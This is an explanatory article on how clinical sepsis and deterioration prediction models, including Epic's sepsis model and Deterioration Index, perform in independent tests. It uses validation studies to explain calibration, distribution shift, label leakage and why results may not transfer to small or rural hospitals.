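# Why clinical AI validated elsewhere can fail at small, underrepresented hospitals

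## What does it mean for a clinical AI model to be validated?

A clinical prediction model is a program that estimates how likely a patient is to have a condition or develop it soon. Many hospitals run these models inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds their patients' vital signs, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions. When a patient's estimate is high, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. Two common targets are sepsis and deterioration, which means that a hospital patient is becoming sick enough to need intensive care or be at risk of dying.

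These models are already in wide use. Epic Systems, which makes the most common electronic health record system in the United States, released a sepsis model in 2018 and, in 2022, a second version that hospitals can retrain on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's count that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

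Developers built and tested most clinical AI models at large hospitals, so a small rural hospital that uses one is usually relying on evidence about patients at other hospitals. People often call such a model "validated", which makes it sound certified, and several statisticians who study these models would rather drop the word.

### How a sepsis alert works

The CDC, the US public health agency, defines sepsis in *About Sepsis* as the body's extreme response to an infection. Without fast treatment, it can lead to organ failure and death. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care. The signs include fever, a fast heart rate, confusion and shortness of breath, which all have many other causes, and no single test can confirm sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult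 Guidelines* (2026) treat it as a clinical diagnosis, which a doctor makes by considering all the evidence together. This is why a program that monitors many weak signs at once is appealing.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly every step in the use of COMPOSER, a neural network in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. After a patient arrives, a nurse enters the vital signs and the laboratory returns its results. Once an hour, a cloud platform pulls these from the EHR, along with the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines. The model then scores the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours, or returns "indeterminate" if the data are too unlike its training data.

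The next step is to choose an alert threshold, the score above which staff get a notification. The San Diego team chose a threshold that would catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work, about one in five alerts at that threshold was for a patient with sepsis.

A score above the threshold goes back into the EHR and triggers an advisory, which appears only when a nurse opens that patient's chart. The advisory lists the main factors behind the score and includes a chat window for reaching the physician. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately. The first answer silences the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12. Over five months, the two departments averaged 235 alerts a month, and nurses chose to notify the physician in roughly 55% of cases.

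The physician then has to decide whether the patient has sepsis. The SCCM guidelines call for blood cultures and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues get too little blood. If sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock, they advise giving antibiotics, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow a quick investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if concern remains. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low.

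Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke University Hospital sent alerts from a system called Sepsis Watch to rapid response nurses because an earlier alert had shown that frontline staff were tired of alerts. Before launching COMPOSER, San Diego ran it in silent mode, in which the model scored live patients and a group of physicians reviewed the output, but the nurses on the floor did not see it. The team adjusted the algorithm based on those reviews.

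### What the usual measurements measure

In an invented example, a model estimates the risk of sepsis for ten patients and triggers an alert when its estimate is 60% or more. Two of the patients, A and D, turn out to have sepsis.

| Patient | Stated risk | Alert? | Sepsis? | Stated risk, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | Yes | 45% |
| B | 80% | Yes | No | 40% |
| C | 70% | Yes | No | 35% |
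| D | 60% | Yes | Yes | 30% |
| E | 40% | No | No | 20% |
| F | 20% | No | No | 10% |
| G | 15% | No | No | 7.5% |
| H | 10% | No | No | 5% |
| I | 10% | No | No | 5% |
| J | 5% | No | No | 2.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Here it is two out of two, or 100%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Here it is six out of eight, or 75%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which is two out of four, or 50%. PPV determines how often a nurse's effort in answering an alert is worthwhile. It also depends on how common the condition is among the patients.

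All three numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it to 85% eliminates the two false alarms, which brings PPV and specificity to 100%, but the model then misses patient D and sensitivity drops to 50%.

The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table has two patients with sepsis and eight without, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Patient A scores higher than all eight patients without sepsis, and patient D scores higher than all but B and C. The patient with sepsis therefore has the higher score in 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

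So this model ranks patients well. Its stated risks are nonetheless wrong. They add up to 400%, which amounts to a prediction of four sepsis cases among the ten patients, and there were two. This is a failure of calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed rates. Halving every risk, as in the last column, brings the predicted total down to two. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. (A hospital that halved the risks and forgot to move its 60% threshold would never get another alert.)

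Statisticians usually summarize calibration with two numbers, the intercept and the slope (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*). The intercept, ideally 0, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. The slope, ideally 1, shows whether their spread is right. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

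The same split occurs in real data. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, but by the end of the period it predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, and 2.8% did.

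Calibration matters even for an alert, where the nurse sees a warning and may never read the score as a percentage, because one hospital's threshold may not suit another. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each system had already tuned the model on its own patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), an overview of the available measures, calls calibration crucial but finds that studies report it less often than how well models rank patients.

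### Validated where, and on whom?

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, by holding some back or by repeatedly resampling the whole set. It mainly guards against overfitting, where a model has learned the quirks of its training patients. Temporal validation uses patients from the same place at a different time. External validation uses patients from places that supplied no training data, although Van Calster and colleagues count a temporal test as external too. Local validation tests the model on patients of the hospital that will use it, and silent mode is one way to do that. For a hospital that buys its model from a vendor, a local test will usually be external as well, but an external validation in Boston is not a local one for a hospital in rural Nebraska.

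Performance often drops when a model is tested on outside data. In one study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, the median AUROC of 104 cardiovascular disease models fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that drop disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the outside patients being more alike, which makes patients harder to rank by risk. A lower AUROC elsewhere is therefore ambiguous. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a single summary number mixes the quality of the model with the difference between two populations.

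Van Calster and colleagues go further and conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and the ways of measuring them vary between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model of death from Covid-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but in a new group of patients, observed deaths could plausibly range from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. A new hospital would therefore have learned very little about its own death rate from those tests.

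This standard is arguably impossible to meet, and the paper largely concedes this. It says good results from tens of varied sites would be "reassuring" but would not guarantee good results at a new one. That is true, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide whether to use the model.

Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, offer a more usable rule, which is that a model can only be valid *for* a particular population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use it, the model should be tested on Hospital A's patients. If Hospital B in London then wants to use the same model, it needs its own test. If Hospital B lacks the data or money for one and has to rely on results from Hospital C, it faces what they call a validation gap, and it should explain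 how the two hospitals differ and why the results might still apply. By the same rule, a hospital that builds a model from a large set of its own patients, for its own use, may not need external validation.

### Three ways the data can shift

The general name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. There are at least three kinds.

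A hospital's patients can differ from those a model was developed on. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a cardiovascular model that was developed in specialist referral hospitals (tertiary care) and then used in ordinary hospital care. Patients in ordinary care were older and had more risk factors, but the outcome was rarer, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

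Hospitals can record data differently. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine lab test, is available. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run that test. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the patient met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count on file.

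Finally, the relation between signs and outcome can differ, so that two patients with identical readings face different risks. If X is the model's input and Y is the outcome, this is a change in P(Y|X), which Azizmalayeri and colleagues call concept drift. When only the mix of patients changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. EuroSCORE looks like a case of concept drift. Between 2001 and 2011, the average risk it predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, implying sicker patients, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Patients with the same profile had become less likely to die, plausibly because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

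Real cases seldom involve only one kind of change. The cardiovascular patients above had more risk factors but fewer events, which suggests that something besides the patient mix had also changed.

### Which hospitals count as small or underrepresented?

"Critical access hospital" is a legal category under Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. *Information for Critical Access Hospitals* (2025), a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the conditions. The hospital may have at most 25 inpatient beds, its acute stays must average 96 hours or less over the year, and it must provide emergency care around the clock. It generally has to be more than 35 miles by road from the next hospital, or more than 15 in mountains or where there are only secondary roads. In return, Medicare pays it 101% of its reasonable costs.

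Rural is a broader label based on location, and many rural hospitals are too big for critical access status. Special provisions also let some hospitals in urban areas count as rural. An independent hospital is not owned by a larger health system. A safety-net hospital treats many uninsured or low-income patients and can be any size and in any location.

People often conflate these groups and draw bad inferences as a result. The two critical access hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues belong to Mass General Brigham, a large system that also includes two major academic centers. They share its EHR and received a model that the system had retrained on about 250,000 patient visits. An independent 25-bed hospital has none of these advantages. MetroHealth in Cleveland, the safety-net hospital in the study by Wong and colleagues, supplied 103,818 visits in about a year, more than any of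 the other three health systems. It serves many poor patients, but it is neither small nor rural, so a good result there is weak evidence about a hospital that is both.

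## How did widely used sepsis alerts perform when independent researchers tested them?

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's original sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. The model performed much worse than Epic had reported. Newer alerts have mostly performed better in tests, and the best result for Epic's second version came from a safety-net hospital.

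### Version 1 at the University of Michigan

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each piece of patient data by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The penalty keeps the weights small, which limits overfitting. Epic built and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Kat Jercich's article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

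The Michigan researchers looked at 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

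Michigan sent an alert when the score reached 6, which happened in 6,971 hospitalizations, nearly one in five. Only 843 of those hospitalizations involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its specificity was 83%.

Staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843 patients, so the count of 843 overstates what the alert could add. Nurses and doctors would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one they were treating late.

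Epic disputed the findings. It told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before turning on the alert. It also said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. In its statement to Jercich, the company described the same 183 patients as people the model would likely have caught and staff might have missed.

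The argument about the threshold is weak. Changing the threshold would not have raised the AUROC above 0.63, and a higher threshold would have caught fewer than a third of the cases. The threshold of 6 was also the hospital's own setting and fell within the range Epic recommended. The argument about tuning is harder to judge. Version 1's weights were fixed, as Dutta and colleagues note, so a hospital could change when the alert fired and who saw it, but could not retrain the model.

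Epic made the opposite complaint about a later test at five hospitals in one health system. TechTarget reported that the model was more accurate than three older scoring systems at high thresholds, but that it was slower and missed more cases. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that this threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both of Epic's replies are correct about thresholds, but no threshold will work well if a model ranks patients poorly.

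Published AUROCs for version 1, the version tested at Michigan, range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A study of nine hospitals, summarized in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

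### What had version 1 learned to predict?

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two sets of results to the labels Epic used to train its model. These labels mark which past patients had sepsis, and Epic took them from hospital bills, Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Hospitals, and departments within them, bill differently, so the same illness can count as sepsis in one place and not in another.

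Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. According to Singh, the model therefore learned to find cases that clinicians had already noticed, at the time they noticed them. These labels are a poor guide to the patients clinicians have not recognized, for whom an alert is most useful. Singh and Epic had used different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts, and Singh did not claim that Epic had miscalculated its results.

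Another fault was that Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns very little from a score that rises after the order. Researchers call this problem label leakage. Information about the answer gets into the model's inputs, which makes the model look more accurate in a test than it is at the bedside.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much timing affected version 1's accuracy. The study covered 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and calculated accuracy three times, using a different time cutoff for the scores in each calculation.

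| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row has little practical meaning because it includes scores for patients who already had sepsis. The middle row shows the usual kind of test, and its result nearly matches the one from 2021. In the bottom row, the model does no better than guessing. This is a serious problem because in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria.

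Label leakage is unlikely to explain all of that last drop, because the record also contains less information early in a stay, which would hurt any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that the shortage of early data accounts for more than half of version 1's drop, and that its reliance on clinicians' orders plausibly accounts for the rest. The simple model also performed about as well as Epic's commercial one.

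A model that detected sepsis before staff did would be useful. Tom Valley, an intensive care physician and one of Kamran's co-authors, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that clinicians still miss many patients with sepsis. An alert might also help by prompting staff to act sooner when they half suspect sepsis, and MetroHealth reported that emergency patients got antibiotics faster when staff could see Epic's alert.

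### Two county emergency departments in Houston

Michigan's hospital is an academic center with many complicated patients, so version 1 might have done better on a more ordinary mix. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston, Ben Taub and Lyndon B. Johnson. More than half of the patients were Hispanic, more than a quarter were Black, and the population was poorer than average. The hospitals had turned the alert on in December 2022, also at a threshold of 6, and the researchers analyzed all 145,885 adult visits in 2023.

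The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, about 5% of the total. Sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of them, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. Reported sensitivity in that window was 14.7%. Counting any alert during the hospital stay raises PPV to 31% and sensitivity to about 41%, but many of those alerts came too late to predict sepsis. Among the 2,253 sepsis patients who had an alert, the median warning time was zero minutes, and half had the alert after sepsis had started.

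The paper gives the number of sepsis cases with an alert in the preceding six hours as 550 in one place and 1,126 in another. Its sensitivity of 14.7% leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside that window. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity is 10% with the smaller count and 21% with the larger. All of these figures are poor for an alert meant to give early warning.

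Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random, and found that it had nearly the same specificity as Epic's (95.5% against 95.3%). Any alert that seldom fires will have high specificity, because it won't flag most patients without sepsis. Epic's alert was not very useful, but it did much better than the random alert, which caught only 1.3% of the sepsis cases.

The paper suggests that Houston's patients differed from those Epic used to build the model, and that racial differences probably contributed to the poor result. That is possible, but the study did not compare the alert's accuracy between racial groups. Version 1 also did badly in Kamran's Michigan sample, where about 80% of patients were white.

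### Version 2 in four health systems

In version 2, Epic replaced the formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It replaced the billing labels with Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both a suspected infection and failing organs. It also let hospitals retrain the model on their own past patients.

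Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits, using data from the period right after each health system switched to it. Version 1 kept running in the background with its output hidden, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They counted a patient as having sepsis if a standard score of organ failure rose by at least two points around the time of a suspected infection. A suspected infection meant that staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. By this definition, 7,401 visits (3.3%) involved sepsis.

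The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University sites were each a single academic referral center. Emory's data came from six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth's from one large safety-net hospital. The researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases so they could compare the sites at the same sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
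|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

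In this table, the model ranked patients least well at the two referral centers and best at the safety-net hospital. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, which tends to be more complicated. The sites where more cases began in the emergency department had higher AUROCs, which fits this explanation.

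MetroHealth's alert system had a higher AUROC than Oregon's, meaning it was better at ranking patients by sepsis risk. But its PPV was lower, meaning a smaller share of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

The PPVs in the table also come from a more favorable way of counting, which counts each visit once, by whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would have to check between 21 and 35 scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

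Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. On the same patients, version 1 had PPVs between 7% and 14% and AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, so it ranked patients fairly well at some sites. Epic's own tests of version 2 at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the independent results agreed with the vendor's figures.

Perhaps the most encouraging result is that version 2 stayed nearly as accurate in a test similar to the one in which version 1 did no better than guessing. Wong and colleagues recalculated version 2's accuracy using only the scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROCs fell by no more than 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site. The model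 therefore does more than reflect what clinicians already suspect, though some leakage may remain because, according to Dutta and colleagues, its inputs include medications.

### What the four-system study leaves open

All four health systems retrained version 2 on their own patients before turning it on, so the study has no results for the model as Epic ships it, which is how a hospital without the data or staff for retraining would use it. None of the four was a small independent hospital. Emory's group included community hospitals, but the paper combines their results with those of the academic hospitals. Even Michigan, the site with the fewest sepsis cases, had 1,345 in four months.

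The test's definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went untreated counts as not having it. The test therefore counts an alert for that patient as a false alarm and doesn't count the lack of an alert as a miss. A hospital that overlooks more sepsis would have more of these cases, and a test like this one could not find them.

Clinicians were also receiving the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, and those orders can make a flagged patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues reply that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2. This suggests that the switch itself did not inflate the count, but version 1 was already sending alerts, so a steady rate can't rule out an effect that both versions share. Testing both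 versions silently, with the alerts hidden from clinicians, would have been more reliable, but the hospitals could not do this because they relied on the alerts to care for patients.

Epic now cites this study in its defense. In a statement to TechTarget about a critical review of the research, the company said that most of the reviewed studies had tested its first-generation models, and that independent researchers had since validated the current one in four health systems. That is a fair answer for a large system that retrains version 2, but it doesn't help patients at the more than 100 organizations that were still using version 1 in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out.

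### A children's alert, and a model that traveled well

Vendors' figures have also proved too optimistic for children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments in a large pediatric health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the child. Sepsis is much rarer in children than in adults, and after the alert went live, the departments had 1,114 sepsis cases in 331,061 visits, or about one in 300.

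The researchers measured accuracy based on how the hospital used the alert, including its threshold and timing, and found that the model did substantially worse than the vendor had reported. They cite local workflows, documentation habits and patient populations as reasons why published figures are hard to apply to a new hospital. Treatment still became slightly faster after the launch, so the project was not necessarily worthless.

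Another pediatric team built its own model for a much narrower purpose. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model*, a preprint from an urban academic health system, covers emergency patients whom doctors were sending to intensive care and who had received fluids but not yet antibiotics. In this group, the local model had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.58 for a vendor's model. The comparison favors the local model because the researchers designed it for exactly these children. A general emergency department alert is meant to separate the very sick from the many who are not, which is easier than distinguishing among children who are all very sick. Still, the vendor's model was only a little better than guessing for the children in whom a missed case matters most.

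Sepsis Watch is the best example of a model that kept its accuracy at new hospitals. Duke University built it for its own emergency department, and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* described its performance at other hospitals as an open question. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency visits from 2020 and 2021 at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 across the sites. At Duke, the developers had measured 0.88 for predicting sepsis within the next four hours.

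False alarms would still have been common at Summa. The paper reports that the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over every level of sensitivity, ranged from 0.18 to 0.25. When a condition is rare enough, most of a model's alerts can be false even if it ranks patients almost perfectly.

The Summa result has two limitations. The study used past records, so it does not show how the model would perform once nurses had started responding to it. It was also external but not fully independent, because William Ratliff and Mark Sendak, who co-wrote it, also worked on introducing Sepsis Watch at Duke. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Michigan's researchers had no such stake in Epic's model.

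### What separates the successes from the failures?

Performance depends partly on the model itself. Wong and colleagues compared versions 1 and 2 of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, so differences between hospitals can't explain why version 2 performed better. But Epic had changed the labels, the mathematical method and the option to retrain all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

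For a small hospital, the most important question is what produced the gain. If most of it came from better labels and a better method, the hospital can get most of the benefit by switching to version 2 without retraining it. If it came from local retraining, the hospital needs enough past sepsis cases of its own to train on, or a larger partner to supply them. Testing version 2 without local retraining at the same four sites would largely answer this question.

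Valan and colleagues present the Summa result as a demonstration that Duke's model is portable, which is some evidence that retraining is not always necessary. The pediatric result suggests that hospitals can't count on this. Neither the vendor's reputation nor the sophistication of the method predicts whether a model will work at a given hospital without retraining.

The setting seems to matter too. Summa's test covered only emergency departments, and version 2 did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Emergency departments see many people with minor problems, whom almost any model can rank below a patient with sepsis. Version 1 also had this easier task in Houston, but its alert gave no useful warning in half of the cases it flagged.

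A hospital's wealth or prestige explains very little about how well the alerts performed. Version 1 did badly at a leading academic center and at two county hospitals, and version 2 did better at a safety-net hospital than at the academic centers. We can learn little about the effect of size from these studies, because the hospitals barely differ in size. Even at Summa, a community system, the four emergency departments averaged about 25,000 visits a year each.

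These studies also have a selection effect, because they include only hospitals where somebody was able to test a model on the patients. Hospitals with researchers on staff are likely to be better at installing and adjusting the model too. An editorial accompanying the 2021 Michigan study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, urged health systems to support data scientists who can evaluate these models locally. It also warned that more complex models might make local testing impossible for health systems, which would leave the burden of proof with the developers.

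The wider literature gives a hospital little basis for predicting how well a sepsis model will work there. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.91. Some of the researchers work for a medical AI company, but the team acknowledges that the evidence is weak, since most of the studies used past records and many drew on the same few public collections of patient data. They estimated that a comparable model in a new setting would have an AUROC between 0.66, barely better than version 1 at Michigan, and a nearly perfect 0.98.

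## Do alerts for general deterioration hold up better?

Alerts for general deterioration hold up somewhat better. The most widely available one, the Epic Deterioration Index, ranks patients by risk about as well as Epic reported, whereas the company's first sepsis model did worse than reported. But in the largest published test, the index ranked patients less accurately than a score nurses can calculate by hand, and its accuracy varied a lot between hospitals.

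Deterioration alerts have a broader target than sepsis alerts. They aim to predict a move to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a death, whatever the cause. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate in this way. These events seem easier to count than sepsis, because the record shows when a patient died or moved to another unit, and counting them doesn't depend on a disputed diagnosis.

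### Three ways to score a patient

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is the simplest of the three, and its formula is public. A nurse records the patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each item adds points to the score based on how far it is from normal. A score of 5 calls for an urgent review, and a score of 7 calls for an emergency response.

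*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the Deterioration Index, a proprietary regression model that Epic released in 2017. Epic trained it to predict a move to intensive care or a call to an emergency team within 12 hours, and death within 38 hours. The index produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic has not published the study in which it developed and tested the index.

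eCART is the most complex. Version 5 uses gradient-boosted trees, like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, and has 97 inputs. Besides vital signs, these include laboratory results, nurses' assessments and trends, such as the patient's highest breathing rate over the past 24 hours. It predicts death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its developers trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals, as Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) report in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. A company called AgileMD sells it.

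### Epic's index on other hospitals' patients

The critical review that Epic answered in its statement to TechTarget was *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), from the New York health system Northwell Health. The team searched for outside tests of all Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 and found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. In the seven studies that tested the Deterioration Index, its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own three test sites. The first sepsis model averaged 0.65.

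The average is a poor guide to how the index will perform at any one hospital. Its results ranged from 0.63, in a group of 500 Covid-19 patients, to 0.85 at one hospital in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system, and chance explains almost none of that variation. The average also draws on few places, with seven of its 15 patient groups from Yale New Haven and four from the University of Michigan.

Hurley Medical Center in Flint, Michigan, is one of the exceptions. Cummings, Blackmer and colleagues (2023) tested the index there and at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.83 at both, although Hurley's patients deteriorated only about half as often. That is encouraging, but Hurley, with more than 11,000 admissions in the study, is not a small hospital.

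Patel and colleagues leave out the test by Byrd and colleagues, which did include rural hospitals. The University of Minnesota's health system ran the index in silent mode, and the researchers analyzed 13,918 stays at eight hospitals in early 2021. Two were academic hospitals and six were community hospitals, and three of the eight were rural.

The index did worse here than in most of the reviewed studies. Its AUROC was 0.76 when the researchers judged every score and 0.69 when they judged each stay by its highest score. At a threshold low enough to catch half of the deteriorations, staff would have had to check 48 flagged scores to find one true case. At a threshold where one in ten flagged scores was right, the index caught only 8% of the deteriorations. It also overestimated patients' risk. Byrd and colleagues give results only for the eight hospitals together, so the index may have done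 better or worse at the three rural ones.

The close match between 0.79 and 0.80 means less than it seems to, because the result depends on how scores are counted. Epic first judged each stay by its highest score and reported an average of 0.80. In late 2022 it switched to judging every score, and its average dropped to 0.71. The studies that Patel and colleagues pooled did not all count scores the same way either.

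Byrd's team read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found no clear case of deterioration that staff could have prevented. Staff already knew that most of the patients were critically ill, or had rightly moved them to intensive care for closer monitoring. The sample is small, but the Michigan sepsis study had a similar result, with most of the correctly flagged patients already on antibiotics.

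### The three scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays between 2019 and 2023. The patients were on the wards of Yale New Haven's seven campuses: two major academic centers, three community teaching hospitals and two community hospitals without teaching programs. The table shows the three scores described above.

| | eCART | NEWS | Epic Deterioration Index |
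|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all campuses | 0.895 | 0.829 | 0.808 |
| AUROC, best campus (B) | 0.931 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| AUROC, worst campus (F) | 0.866 | 0.784 | 0.727 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.065 | 0.086 | 0.129 |
| PPV per score, at a threshold that catches about half of cases | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| Median warning at a higher threshold | 11 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |

eCART won clearly, but the team that ran the comparison includes people from AgileMD. The comparison was also slightly uneven. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterward from stored records, while Epic's index had run live, with whatever gaps and delays the data had at the time. Churpek and colleagues measured what that difference costs. On one large group of patients, eCART's AUROC was 0.825 from stored records and 0.817 live. A loss of that size can't explain eCART's lead over Epic's index. If NEWS lost as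 much, though, its own lead of 0.021 would shrink by more than a third.

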